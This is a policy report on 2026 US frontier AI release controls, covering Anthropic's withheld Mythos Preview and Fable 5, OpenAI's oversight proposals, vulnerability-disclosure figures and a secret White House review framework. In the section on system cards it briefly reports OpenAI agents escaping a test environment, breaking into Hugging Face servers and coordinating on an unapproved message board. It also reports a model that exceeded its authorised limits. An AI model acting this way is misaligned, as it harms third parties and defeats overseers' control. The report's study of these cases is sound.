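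InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, adds that under the new law states could set stricter rules than the federal minimum, and people harmed by a model could still sue a developer that had fully complied. This would leave states more power than Anthropic's position in June, which accepted that Congress might override state safety rules if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

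### Where OpenAI agrees and differs

OpenAI published a plan for mandatory oversight eight days before Anthropic did. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research group, the main difference is that the evaluator could not block a release under OpenAI's plan, whereas the government could block or reverse one under Anthropic's. The institute also found that most of what OpenAI's system would need did not yet exist, including assessment bodies and definitions of the thresholds.

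Later that month, OpenAI accepted the White House's limit on GPT-5.6 but said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Within a week, Altman added that the company would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing development was different from stopping it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

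Altman returned to the subject on 30 November in an essay with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI now supports limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", which refers to systems well beyond today's.

By December, both companies wanted binding national rules for frontier developers, and both wanted a developer to strengthen its safeguards before it built or released more capable models. Both also intended to keep building. They still differed on who could stop a developer from going ahead. Amodei would let an agency stop training, internal use and release. Altman and Brockman do not say who would decide whether a developer's safeguards were good enough to pass one of the shared thresholds they propose. Their proposal would resemble OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework, extended to its rivals, if the developer decided, and would come close to Amodei's fifth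 principle if an agency did.

Last summer Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers police their own industry under government supervision. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Altman praised the idea, which suggests that OpenAI might accept such a body. FINRA can expel a firm, so an AI version could have real power over releases, but the industry would have more influence over it than over an ordinary agency.

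The companies also seem to disagree about state law. Stan (2026) writes in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's top strategist has called the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", and that Brockman helps fund a super PAC, a political fund with no limit on donations, that supports having federal law override state AI laws. Brockman's donations are not company policy, but they make it harder to assume that the two companies mean the same thing by national rules.

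### What existing laws allow

Several governments have passed laws on advanced AI. Most of these measures require developers to report information or let auditors examine their work, and few let an authority block a release. The table describes the two California measures as their sponsors introduced them in 2025.

| Measure | Main duty | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
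| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers of many public services pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | The regulator can hold up the filing or suspend the service |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | None; the state can seek fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers disclose their safety practices | None in Amodei's account, which classes it as a transparency law |
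| California SB 813 | Private bodies approved by the state certify models whose developers apply | None; certification helps a developer defend a lawsuit |
| California AB 1405 | People who audit AI systems enrol with the state | None; it regulates the auditors |

The European Union comes closest to what Anthropic wants. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model and, under Article 93 of the AI Act, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The act calls this a "request", but a developer that ignores it can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before taking such a decision, the Commission must give the developer at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases, and it must state the grounds for the decision.

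The Commission does not approve models before launch, and its power to recall them extends only to the European market. It could have told Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from customers in Paris but not in Chicago. It may also act late if developers' duty to report incidents is weak. The AI Act defines a serious incident in terms suited to complete AI systems, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that reading the definition literally could defeat the purpose of making developers of the underlying models report.

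China, by contrast, assesses many services before the public can use them. Much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot will say, including about politics, so it is a poor guide to how a government might test for cyber risk. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, including those it uses only internally.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed this ban when they amended the act. Even the original bill did not create a licensing office. The developer would have judged first whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state could have sued if it disagreed.

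A reporting law can still affect releases indirectly. If a company publicly promises to test for some danger and then skips the test, officials can pursue that breach. But if the company publishes weak plans and follows them, officials have nothing to enforce under such a law.

### An official as the point of failure

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan depends too heavily on the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes pages about how to control AI but nothing about how to control the officials who could switch it off. A president could use that power to punish a company he disliked. A regulator hoping for a job in the industry could approve a dangerous model. Chinese officials already use their pre-release checks partly to control political speech.

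One reply is that American officials already have such a power. Lutnick took two models off the market with a letter, under a law that allows little judicial review, so refusing to pass a statute does not remove the point of failure. This argument is strong for recalls but weaker for the rest of Amodei's plan, which would give officials more authority than anyone in government had claimed in June. They could also stop training and internal use, and block models that posed no imminent danger.

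Congress would do better to divide the power to block a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would limit that power to the most serious cases, where a developer has broken clear standards or its model poses a substantial risk to public safety. Congress could then have one body test the model, another decide whether to block it, and a third hear the appeal.

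Aviation law shows how quickly an appeal can work. The FAA can suspend a certificate immediately in an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. It has 60 days to decide the full appeal. On that timetable, Anthropic could have had a ruling on the supposed emergency by 19 June, eleven days before Lutnick lifted the controls.

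An appeal protects a company whose release is wrongly blocked, but does little when a regulator fails to block a release that it should. The developer will not appeal, and the people whom the model might harm do not know that they are at risk. If the regulator published its reasons, outside researchers could at least dispute the decision. On balance, Le Pogam's objection is a good reason to reject a loosely worded power to block releases, but not to reject every such power.

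### Laws that fall behind the technology

The other main objection is that such a law can soon be out of date. Amodei himself complains that policy moves slowly, and AI models change several times a year. A law meant for only the most powerful models can soon cover ordinary ones. Lawfare makes this criticism of the RAISE Act and of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Both used the amount of computing in training to decide which models to regulate, which Lawfare says may also be a poor measure of danger.

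Anthropic's own proposal is an example. A critic quoted by Hot Air says the sample legislation that the company's lobbyists circulated set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which the EU chose three years ago, while today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. At that threshold, a model could count as frontier with one hundredth of the computing that the leading models use. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶, a tenth of what those models use. The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt most small companies, but not a large company's minor models.

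Supporters reply that Congress need not write the number into the law. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law can also set up the institutions that make and apply rules. One of her examples is a register of frontier models, from which a government would learn which models exist before deciding what to restrict. Amodei's plan partly follows this approach, since an agency would set the capability thresholds and could lengthen the waiting period. EU law also lets the Commission change the computing threshold as the technology develops.

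This largely answers the objection about time, but it makes Le Pogam's worry more serious, because more depends on who runs an agency when it can change more without returning to Congress. A sensible compromise would be for Congress to set the procedure, the grounds for blocking a release and the right of appeal, which do not go out of date as models improve, and for the agency to update tests and thresholds in public. The agency would still need enough skilled staff to make those updates, which no statute can guarantee.

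### Congress in December 2026

By 4 December, Congress had not given anyone the power to block AI releases. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation had largely stalled, with Republicans following a president who had dismissed calls for regulation. Trump argues that strict rules would help China catch up. Amodei's latest proposals also met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

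Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently because they think slowing its development is not enough. Amodei urged Congress to pass three bills immediately, which The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) names as the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. These bills concern exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and would not settle who can block a model's release in the United States.

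Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, after a midterm campaign in which many voters expressed anger about AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Passing a law before 2029 therefore probably requires either his consent or many Republican votes.

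States may act before Congress does. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. A state could try to ban a dangerous model within its borders, and a ban in a large state like California might change what a company releases nationwide. But Congress can override state laws, even without creating a federal power to block releases.

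## The view that models should be released broadly, and whether delay prevents harm

A power to block releases is worth having only if holding a model back prevents harm, and people who favour broad release doubt that it usually does. They think developers should offer a new model to everyone once it has reasonable safeguards, and that anyone who wants a delay should have to justify it.

Supporters of broad release argue largely that restrictions bind defenders more than attackers. A hospital's security team uses the models that the law and its contracts allow, while a criminal can use a stolen account, an older model or an open-weight one. A limit on the newest model may therefore hinder the hospital more than the criminal. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not".

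Defenders also have less and less time to fix a reported flaw before attackers exploit it. AI Village, a group that has organised public events to test the safeguards of AI models, argues in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that many independent programmers now depend on AI to keep up.

Supporters of broad release also argue that other models soon match a withheld one. If a rival releases an equally capable model a month later, the delay has deprived defenders of a month's use while barely hindering attackers. Anthropic similarly predicted that other models would soon match Mythos Preview, but concluded that selected defenders needed a head start.

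Restricting a release gives power to those who choose the early users and to the users they choose. Project Glasswing left out most of the volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs, and AI Village points out that many of these volunteers are not American, so they also lost access under the June order. People without access also can't check the developer's claims about the model.

### The open letter on Fable 5

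On Sunday 14 June, two days after the Commerce Department's order, a group of security researchers and executives led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. They asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and to commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and Fortune (2026) counted more than 125 two days later. The signatories included Katie Moussouris, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA.

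The signatories wrote that AI had made it much easier to find software flaws and write attacks that exploit them. But they thought Anthropic's models were "quite good but not uniquely good" at this, in the words of Justin Hendrix, who interviewed Stamos about the letter. The weakness Amazon's researchers had reported also existed in other leading models, so an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could use one of those.

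Moussouris also said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). She turned out to be partly right, since Anthropic's new filter also refused harmless requests more often.

The letter makes a strong case against the June order, which took Fable 5 away from American defenders along with everyone else, but a weaker one against Project Glasswing. In April, Anthropic gave some defenders a tool that attackers did not have, and defenders outside the programme kept every tool they already used. A general release might have helped those defenders, but it would also have given attackers the new tool.

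### Disagreements among supporters of broad release

David Sacks represents those most worried about losing ground to China. After the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, he said Trump had promised to win the AI race by being "pro-innovation" and warned that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Two weeks earlier, he had defended the order against Anthropic. These positions are compatible if broad release is the rule and serious, unrepaired faults are exceptions. But someone must decide which faults are serious, and Sacks and the signatories disagreed about the first case.

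Many of the signatories could accept substantial regulation. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, agrees that states have a right to regulate their companies and technologies. It objected to how officials handled Fable 5 and to any standard that requires unbreakable safeguards, since no developer could meet it.

The letter was also compatible with developers restricting their own models. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners before the order, so lifting the controls would have restored that limit rather than opening the model to everyone. OpenAI also objected to government control of access but later released its own models in stages.

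Developers of open-weight models go furthest toward broad release, because they give up control over who uses a model once they publish it. Users get a model that nobody can take away. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several such benefits: users can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a particular job and rely on it not to change, and researchers can study it in ways that a hosted model does not allow. These benefits looked more valuable after the June order.

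The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. TechInformed reports that the licence requires some businesses that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement with Moonshot, and requires large products to display Moonshot's branding. Those conditions protect Moonshot's business, but they would do little to stop a criminal from running a private copy.

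The argument for broad release is weakest for open weights. If Moonshot publishes a dangerous model by mistake, it cannot recall the weights, whereas Anthropic can correct a mistaken delay of a harmless model by releasing it the following month. A supporter of broad release can therefore reasonably want hosted models released quickly but want more caution before a developer publishes weights.

### What Glasswing found and fixed

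Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report dated 22 May, covers most of the nine weeks for which the company restricted Mythos Preview.

Anthropic reached its total of more than 10,000 serious flaws by adding up the partners' counts of flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla, which also tested the model, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total, but it noted that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

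The figures for open-source software are better because Anthropic searched more than 1,000 projects itself and has kept a public count. Six outside security firms check many of the findings before anyone reports them to the maintainers who look after a project's code. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May figures below in a mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, except for the number of possible flaws, which comes from the progress report. Anthropic (2026) published the November figures.

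| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had fixed about 6 per cent of the reported flaws by May and 12 per cent by November. The true share could be higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without an outside check, some of which may be false alarms. But Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainers release a patch, even if few users have installed it. The November column also includes flaws that other Claude models found, so it overstates what Mythos Preview achieved alone.

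Outsiders have found problems with the count. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, although Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Garrity also notes that Daniel Stenberg received five Mythos findings about curl, a common tool for transferring data, and only one was a real vulnerability.

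Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws between October and November because many reports turned out to be duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The outside firms still confirm over 90 per cent of the findings they review, but they count a flaw as real even if the maintainers already know about it or see no need to fix it.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The May figures support his complaint about the patches. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. This is harder to judge because the most careful public tests measure how well a model carries out an attack. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of earlier models on those tests. Anthropic acknowledges that many publicly available models can find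 large numbers of flaws.

Repairs remained slow. Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to send fewer reports. Giving more people access to Mythos Preview would have added to the backlog of unrepaired flaws unless they also helped with repairs.

But Anthropic's progress report also contains a good argument for wider access. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool for business customers, those customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over twenty times the number of known open-source fixes at that point. Anthropic attributes this largely to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for a volunteer to do it. This supports giving good models to people who can fix the vulnerabilities they find, although these customers used a weaker model than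 the one Anthropic was withholding.

### How much time the restriction bought

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack in which a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises the results. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

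OpenAI caught up within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's full attack simulations, and that the institute concluded recent gains were not limited to one family of models. UK AISI dates both results to April.

The table starts from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since announcement |
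|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5, a closed model, achieves comparable results | Less than a month |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, with safeguards | 9 weeks |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards | 13 weeks |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3, still weaker than Mythos Preview | 14 weeks |
| 7 August to 7 November | An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, if UK AISI's estimated lag applies | 4 to 7 months |

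The date when attackers could first use a model comparable to Mythos Preview depends on the attacker. Those who could get past a closed model's safeguards might have had one in the spring, while those who needed a model without effective safeguards had to wait for open-weight models.

UK AISI estimated the lag in the last row by finding older closed models that performed about as well as each new open-weight model and counting the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In the longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, gave a similar range of five to seven months in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source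 AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

Applying this estimate to Mythos Preview is risky. The closed models used for comparison were released no later than February, before the jump in April, and UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. That jump was unusually large. In February, UK AISI had estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that pace. An open-weight developer might therefore need longer than usual to catch up.

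The tests have other limits. UK AISI has only a few long simulations, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one. None of the simulated networks has defenders who respond to an attack. UK AISI also did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which could make the lag look slightly longer than it is. The estimate covers only cyber tasks, so it provides little evidence of how long a restriction would delay misuse in biology.

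Tests of Kimi K3 provide a partial check on UK AISI's estimate of the lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between one success and Mythos Preview's three could be luck. The average is more informative. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, one more than Opus 4.6 had managed in the earlier test. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so this suggests a lag of about five months, which is within UK AISI's range.

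Kimi K3 was further behind at writing attacks. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, it scored 32 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. It never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Axios had reported in late June that two security evaluations showed Chinese systems already level with the best American models on cybersecurity. The Kimi K3 results suggest that claim was too broad, although a Chinese model may well match American ones at spotting particular flaws, as Kimi K2.7 did with those in Amazon's report.

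On this evidence, defenders had at least three months before an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview, and probably four to seven months before one matched it. Anthropic's decision to withhold the model accounts for only the first nine weeks of that time. From 9 June, the public could use Fable 5, except during the 18 days of the Commerce Department's order, and defenders relied on its safeguards to prevent misuse.

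If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April with equally good safeguards, attackers might have gained very little. But in May the company said that no developer, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough for such a model. The nine-week delay therefore also gave Anthropic time to build them.

### Whether defenders used the time

A delay helps only if defenders fix important flaws faster than attackers gain the ability to find them. On the open-source figures, defenders were falling behind. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported flaws rose by about 3,500 and the number of known fixes by 532, so the backlog nearly tripled. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) calculated in June that at the pace so far, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years just to pass on what its models had already found. Many of those findings will be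 false or trivial, but 2.4 years is still several times longer than UK AISI's estimated lag.

The flaws were there before Mythos Preview found them, so a backlog does not endanger users unless somebody else finds them too. Garrity's later check identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were evidently finding some of the same flaws. An attacker with a good open-weight model could do so as well.

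Some fixes matter far more than others. One patched flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. Repairing that flaw and hundreds in Firefox may protect more people than fixing several thousand minor bugs in obscure projects. The head start appears to have removed some dangerous flaws from widely used software but left most of the reported open-source flaws without a known fix when the estimated period ended.

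Records of attacks do not show a surge in damage in the first half of 2026. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) traced 126 published vulnerabilities to Glasswing, of which attackers are known to have exploited one, in the publishing software Ghost. Attackers had exploited 1.3 per cent of all the vulnerabilities in his data found with AI's help, about the same as the rate for vulnerabilities in general. The security company Recorded Future (2026) found that most attacks involving AI in that period still added it to existing methods.

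Garrity concludes that the danger was overhyped and that giving defenders better models probably helps them more than it helps attackers. One worrying sign in his data is that the median time between the publication of a flaw and the first known attack on it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, which leaves users less time to install a patch. However, roughly 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication, as in earlier years.

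A lack of attacks could mean that the restriction worked or that it was unnecessary. OpenAI faced the same ambiguity after withholding GPT-2. Garrity's figures also stop at the end of June, before Kimi K3 and before an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview according to UK AISI's lag, so they could not include the attacks that the head start was meant to prevent.

Better data could settle much of this. The partners could publish the dates on which they found and fixed each serious flaw, and estimate how many of their users had installed the fix by August and by November. UK AISI could run The Last Ones on each new open-weight model until one matched Mythos Preview, and record the date, which would replace the estimated lag with a measured one. Researchers could then examine the flaws attackers exploited after that date and count how many the partners had already found and how many they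 had fixed in time.

To judge whether withholding Mythos Preview prevented harm, researchers would also need to know how many of the flaws it found could have been found by models that were public in April. They could test this by giving those models the same code and computing budget. If the public models found most of the flaws, attackers could have found them too, and withholding Mythos Preview protected little. If they found only a few, that would suggest the restriction denied attackers a capability they didn't already have.

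Anthropic already publishes part of the evidence. For each open-source finding, it releases a hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw. When it later reveals those details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company has not changed them. This ledger of hashes does not cover the partners' own products, where most of the 10,000 serious flaws were, but the partners could publish dates and totals for those without telling attackers where to look.

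## What the public can see of each kind of decision

Outsiders can use the hashes to check that Anthropic has not rewritten its account of a software flaw, but they rarely get evidence that strong about a release decision. The table compares four decisions from 2026. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI restricted GPT-6.1 Astra on their own initiative. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, and the Commerce Department ordered the limit on Fable 5.

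| | Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-5.6 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given | It could find serious software flaws and turn them into attacks | It did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | The government's request, and uses that OpenAI could not test in advance | None in the order; officials later spoke of a jailbreak |
| Evidence published | System card, progress report, ledger of flaws | Press accounts of internal tests | OpenAI's own test results | Nothing technical from the government; some tests by Anthropic |
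| Criteria applied | Executives' judgement; the written policy did not require a limit | None reported | None reported | Legal powers, but no technical standard |
| End of the limit | No date | No date; a successor followed | "In the coming weeks" | No public date or condition |
| Route of appeal | None known | None known | None known, but OpenAI could legally refuse | A licence application, or a lawsuit with poor prospects |

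Anthropic gave the fullest account. Much of what people know about the other three decisions came from leaks to the press.

In all four decisions, the criteria are the part the public can see least. Someone who had read Anthropic's policy in March could not have predicted that the company would withhold Mythos Preview. A model's tendency to exceed its instructions does not fit neatly under any of the capabilities that OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks. The export regulations behind the Fable 5 order are public, but they do not indicate how bad a jailbreak must be before Commerce withdraws a model.

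The order is slightly easier to challenge than the other kinds of decision. Legion LegalTech could sue over it within eleven days because it was a government decision. A company that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing had no comparable decision to challenge in court.

### What a system card lets readers check

Laws such as California's SB 53 require large developers to publish some safety information. Beyond that, developers decide which tests to run, which results to publish and how much to explain, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. A longer report is not necessarily easier to understand. Readers of Google's 217-page report on Gemini 4 Argon had trouble interpreting its scores.

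In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that its policy did not require the limit on the model's release. Anyone can check this statement against the policy, which is public, but readers must still accept Anthropic's own assessment of what the model could do.

Readers could not test the model's hacking skills in April because only selected organisations had access. Later evidence from outsiders, especially UK AISI's simulated attacks, fairly strongly supports the central claim that the model was unusually good at hacking.

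Anthropic's motives are much harder to check. A shortage of computing power could also have made a limited preview convenient. Officials suspected such a shortage, but Anthropic denied it. A system card cannot show whether this influenced the decision, because a company can report every test accurately and still leave out a commercial reason.

Cards also tend to give scores and summaries, but an investigator would want the full record of what a model did. OpenAI has shown that it can share such records. In July, some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government. On the same day, two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research,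 published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts, in which they reconstructed how roughly 1,200 AI agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

The transcripts are far better evidence than a summary, because METR and Redwood could have read them and reached a different conclusion from OpenAI's. But they saw the transcripts because OpenAI invited them. OpenAI was also explaining an attack on another business that had already disclosed it, so it could hardly have stayed silent. A developer that quietly postpones a product faces much less pressure to share its internal records.

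Government testers could fill some of the gap. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, including some of models that developers had not released. In June, however, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. CAISI and UK AISI later published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, so any such instruction either had exceptions or did not last. But Kimi K3 was a Chinese model that anyone could already download. When CAISI examined the safeguards on Fable 5, the public learned its opinion from Anthropic, which stood to gain from a favourable one.

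### The unpublished review framework

Officials were even less open about their own procedure. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished its review framework but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. An official told Axios that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

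The next day officials previewed the framework for a group of companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, says the group included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, cites a report that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from these conversations. Both accounts could be true if a few small firms attended but most were not invited.

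A week before the meeting, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed the main open questions, including how the review would work and whether it was really voluntary. Even some industry figures who attended felt afterward that officials had given little guidance, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Others at the meeting said this was because the framework would keep changing along with the technology.

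The secrecy annoyed people who agree on little else about AI. Chris McGuire, who had also criticised the breadth of the Fable 5 order, called it "baffling". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said she was disappointed. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask federal agencies for their records.

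In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They argued that members of Congress needed to see the administration's approach while they worked on their own rules for frontier AI (ARI, 2026). They also wanted the public to be able to oversee the government's reviews.

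Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to four government offices on 7 August and sued them on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It asked the court to hurry because developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. If a reply took a year, officials would already have applied the rules many times by then.

One of the four, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, soon released 132 pages. Officials had blacked out nearly everything except a few participants' names, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text and the documents naming trusted partners.

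On 30 October the government refused to release anything it had found, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of 4 December, there was no report that the framework had been published.

### What the refusal revealed

In a FOIA lawsuit, the government normally has to list each record it withholds and explain why. The list it gave Protect Democracy is informative even though the records are secret. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the 30 records, totaling 60 pages.

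The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The date supports the official's statement that the administration met its deadline, although Forlini described the text that companies reviewed four days later as a draft. A document this short may leave much to officials' discretion.

Another 28 records are messages to AI laboratories, nearly all of them emails. Bot Mutiny says they identify the trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. These messages suggest that officials approved which organisations could use a model first, although the White House denied in July that it grants permission for releases.

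The messages date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September, ten weeks after that preview ended. Officials therefore seem to have continued the practice for other models or for later additions to Mythos 5's list. The published description does not name the models, so the public cannot tell which. It also does not show whether officials ever rejected anyone.

The remaining record is a draft of Trump's executive order, dated 24 May, three days after he cancelled the first signing ceremony. The government identified this draft as the record covering its legal authority for the framework. Relying on a draft is less damaging than it sounds, because officials need little authority to ask companies to cooperate voluntarily. They would need much more to stop a release if a company refused to cooperate.

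Other details of the framework come from anonymous sources. According to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), three people told Axios that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, and exempts open-weight ones. They also said that officials examine each model in a secure environment. The Daily Signal separately reports the exemption and says officials were considering ending it.

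The Blaze also reports that a company's own employees face limits on using a new model during the 30-day review. That would be a major restriction beyond Trump's order, which concerns when outside partners receive a model and does not mention employees. A developer would probably also struggle to fix the problems testers found if its staff could not use the model. This detail may be a misunderstanding and needs confirmation from a better source.

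### The case for secrecy

In its October letter, the government claimed that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Officials have said little publicly about how it could do so, but there is a reasonable argument for keeping at least the test secret.

If the NSA published its tasks, they would soon end up in training data, and a model might then pass by remembering the answers. Some of the tasks may also involve unfixed flaws. Publishing the exact threshold would help a developer avoid review, because it could train a model to score just below the threshold without making it much less dangerous. An intelligence service could learn from the same figures what American officials can detect and what they might miss.

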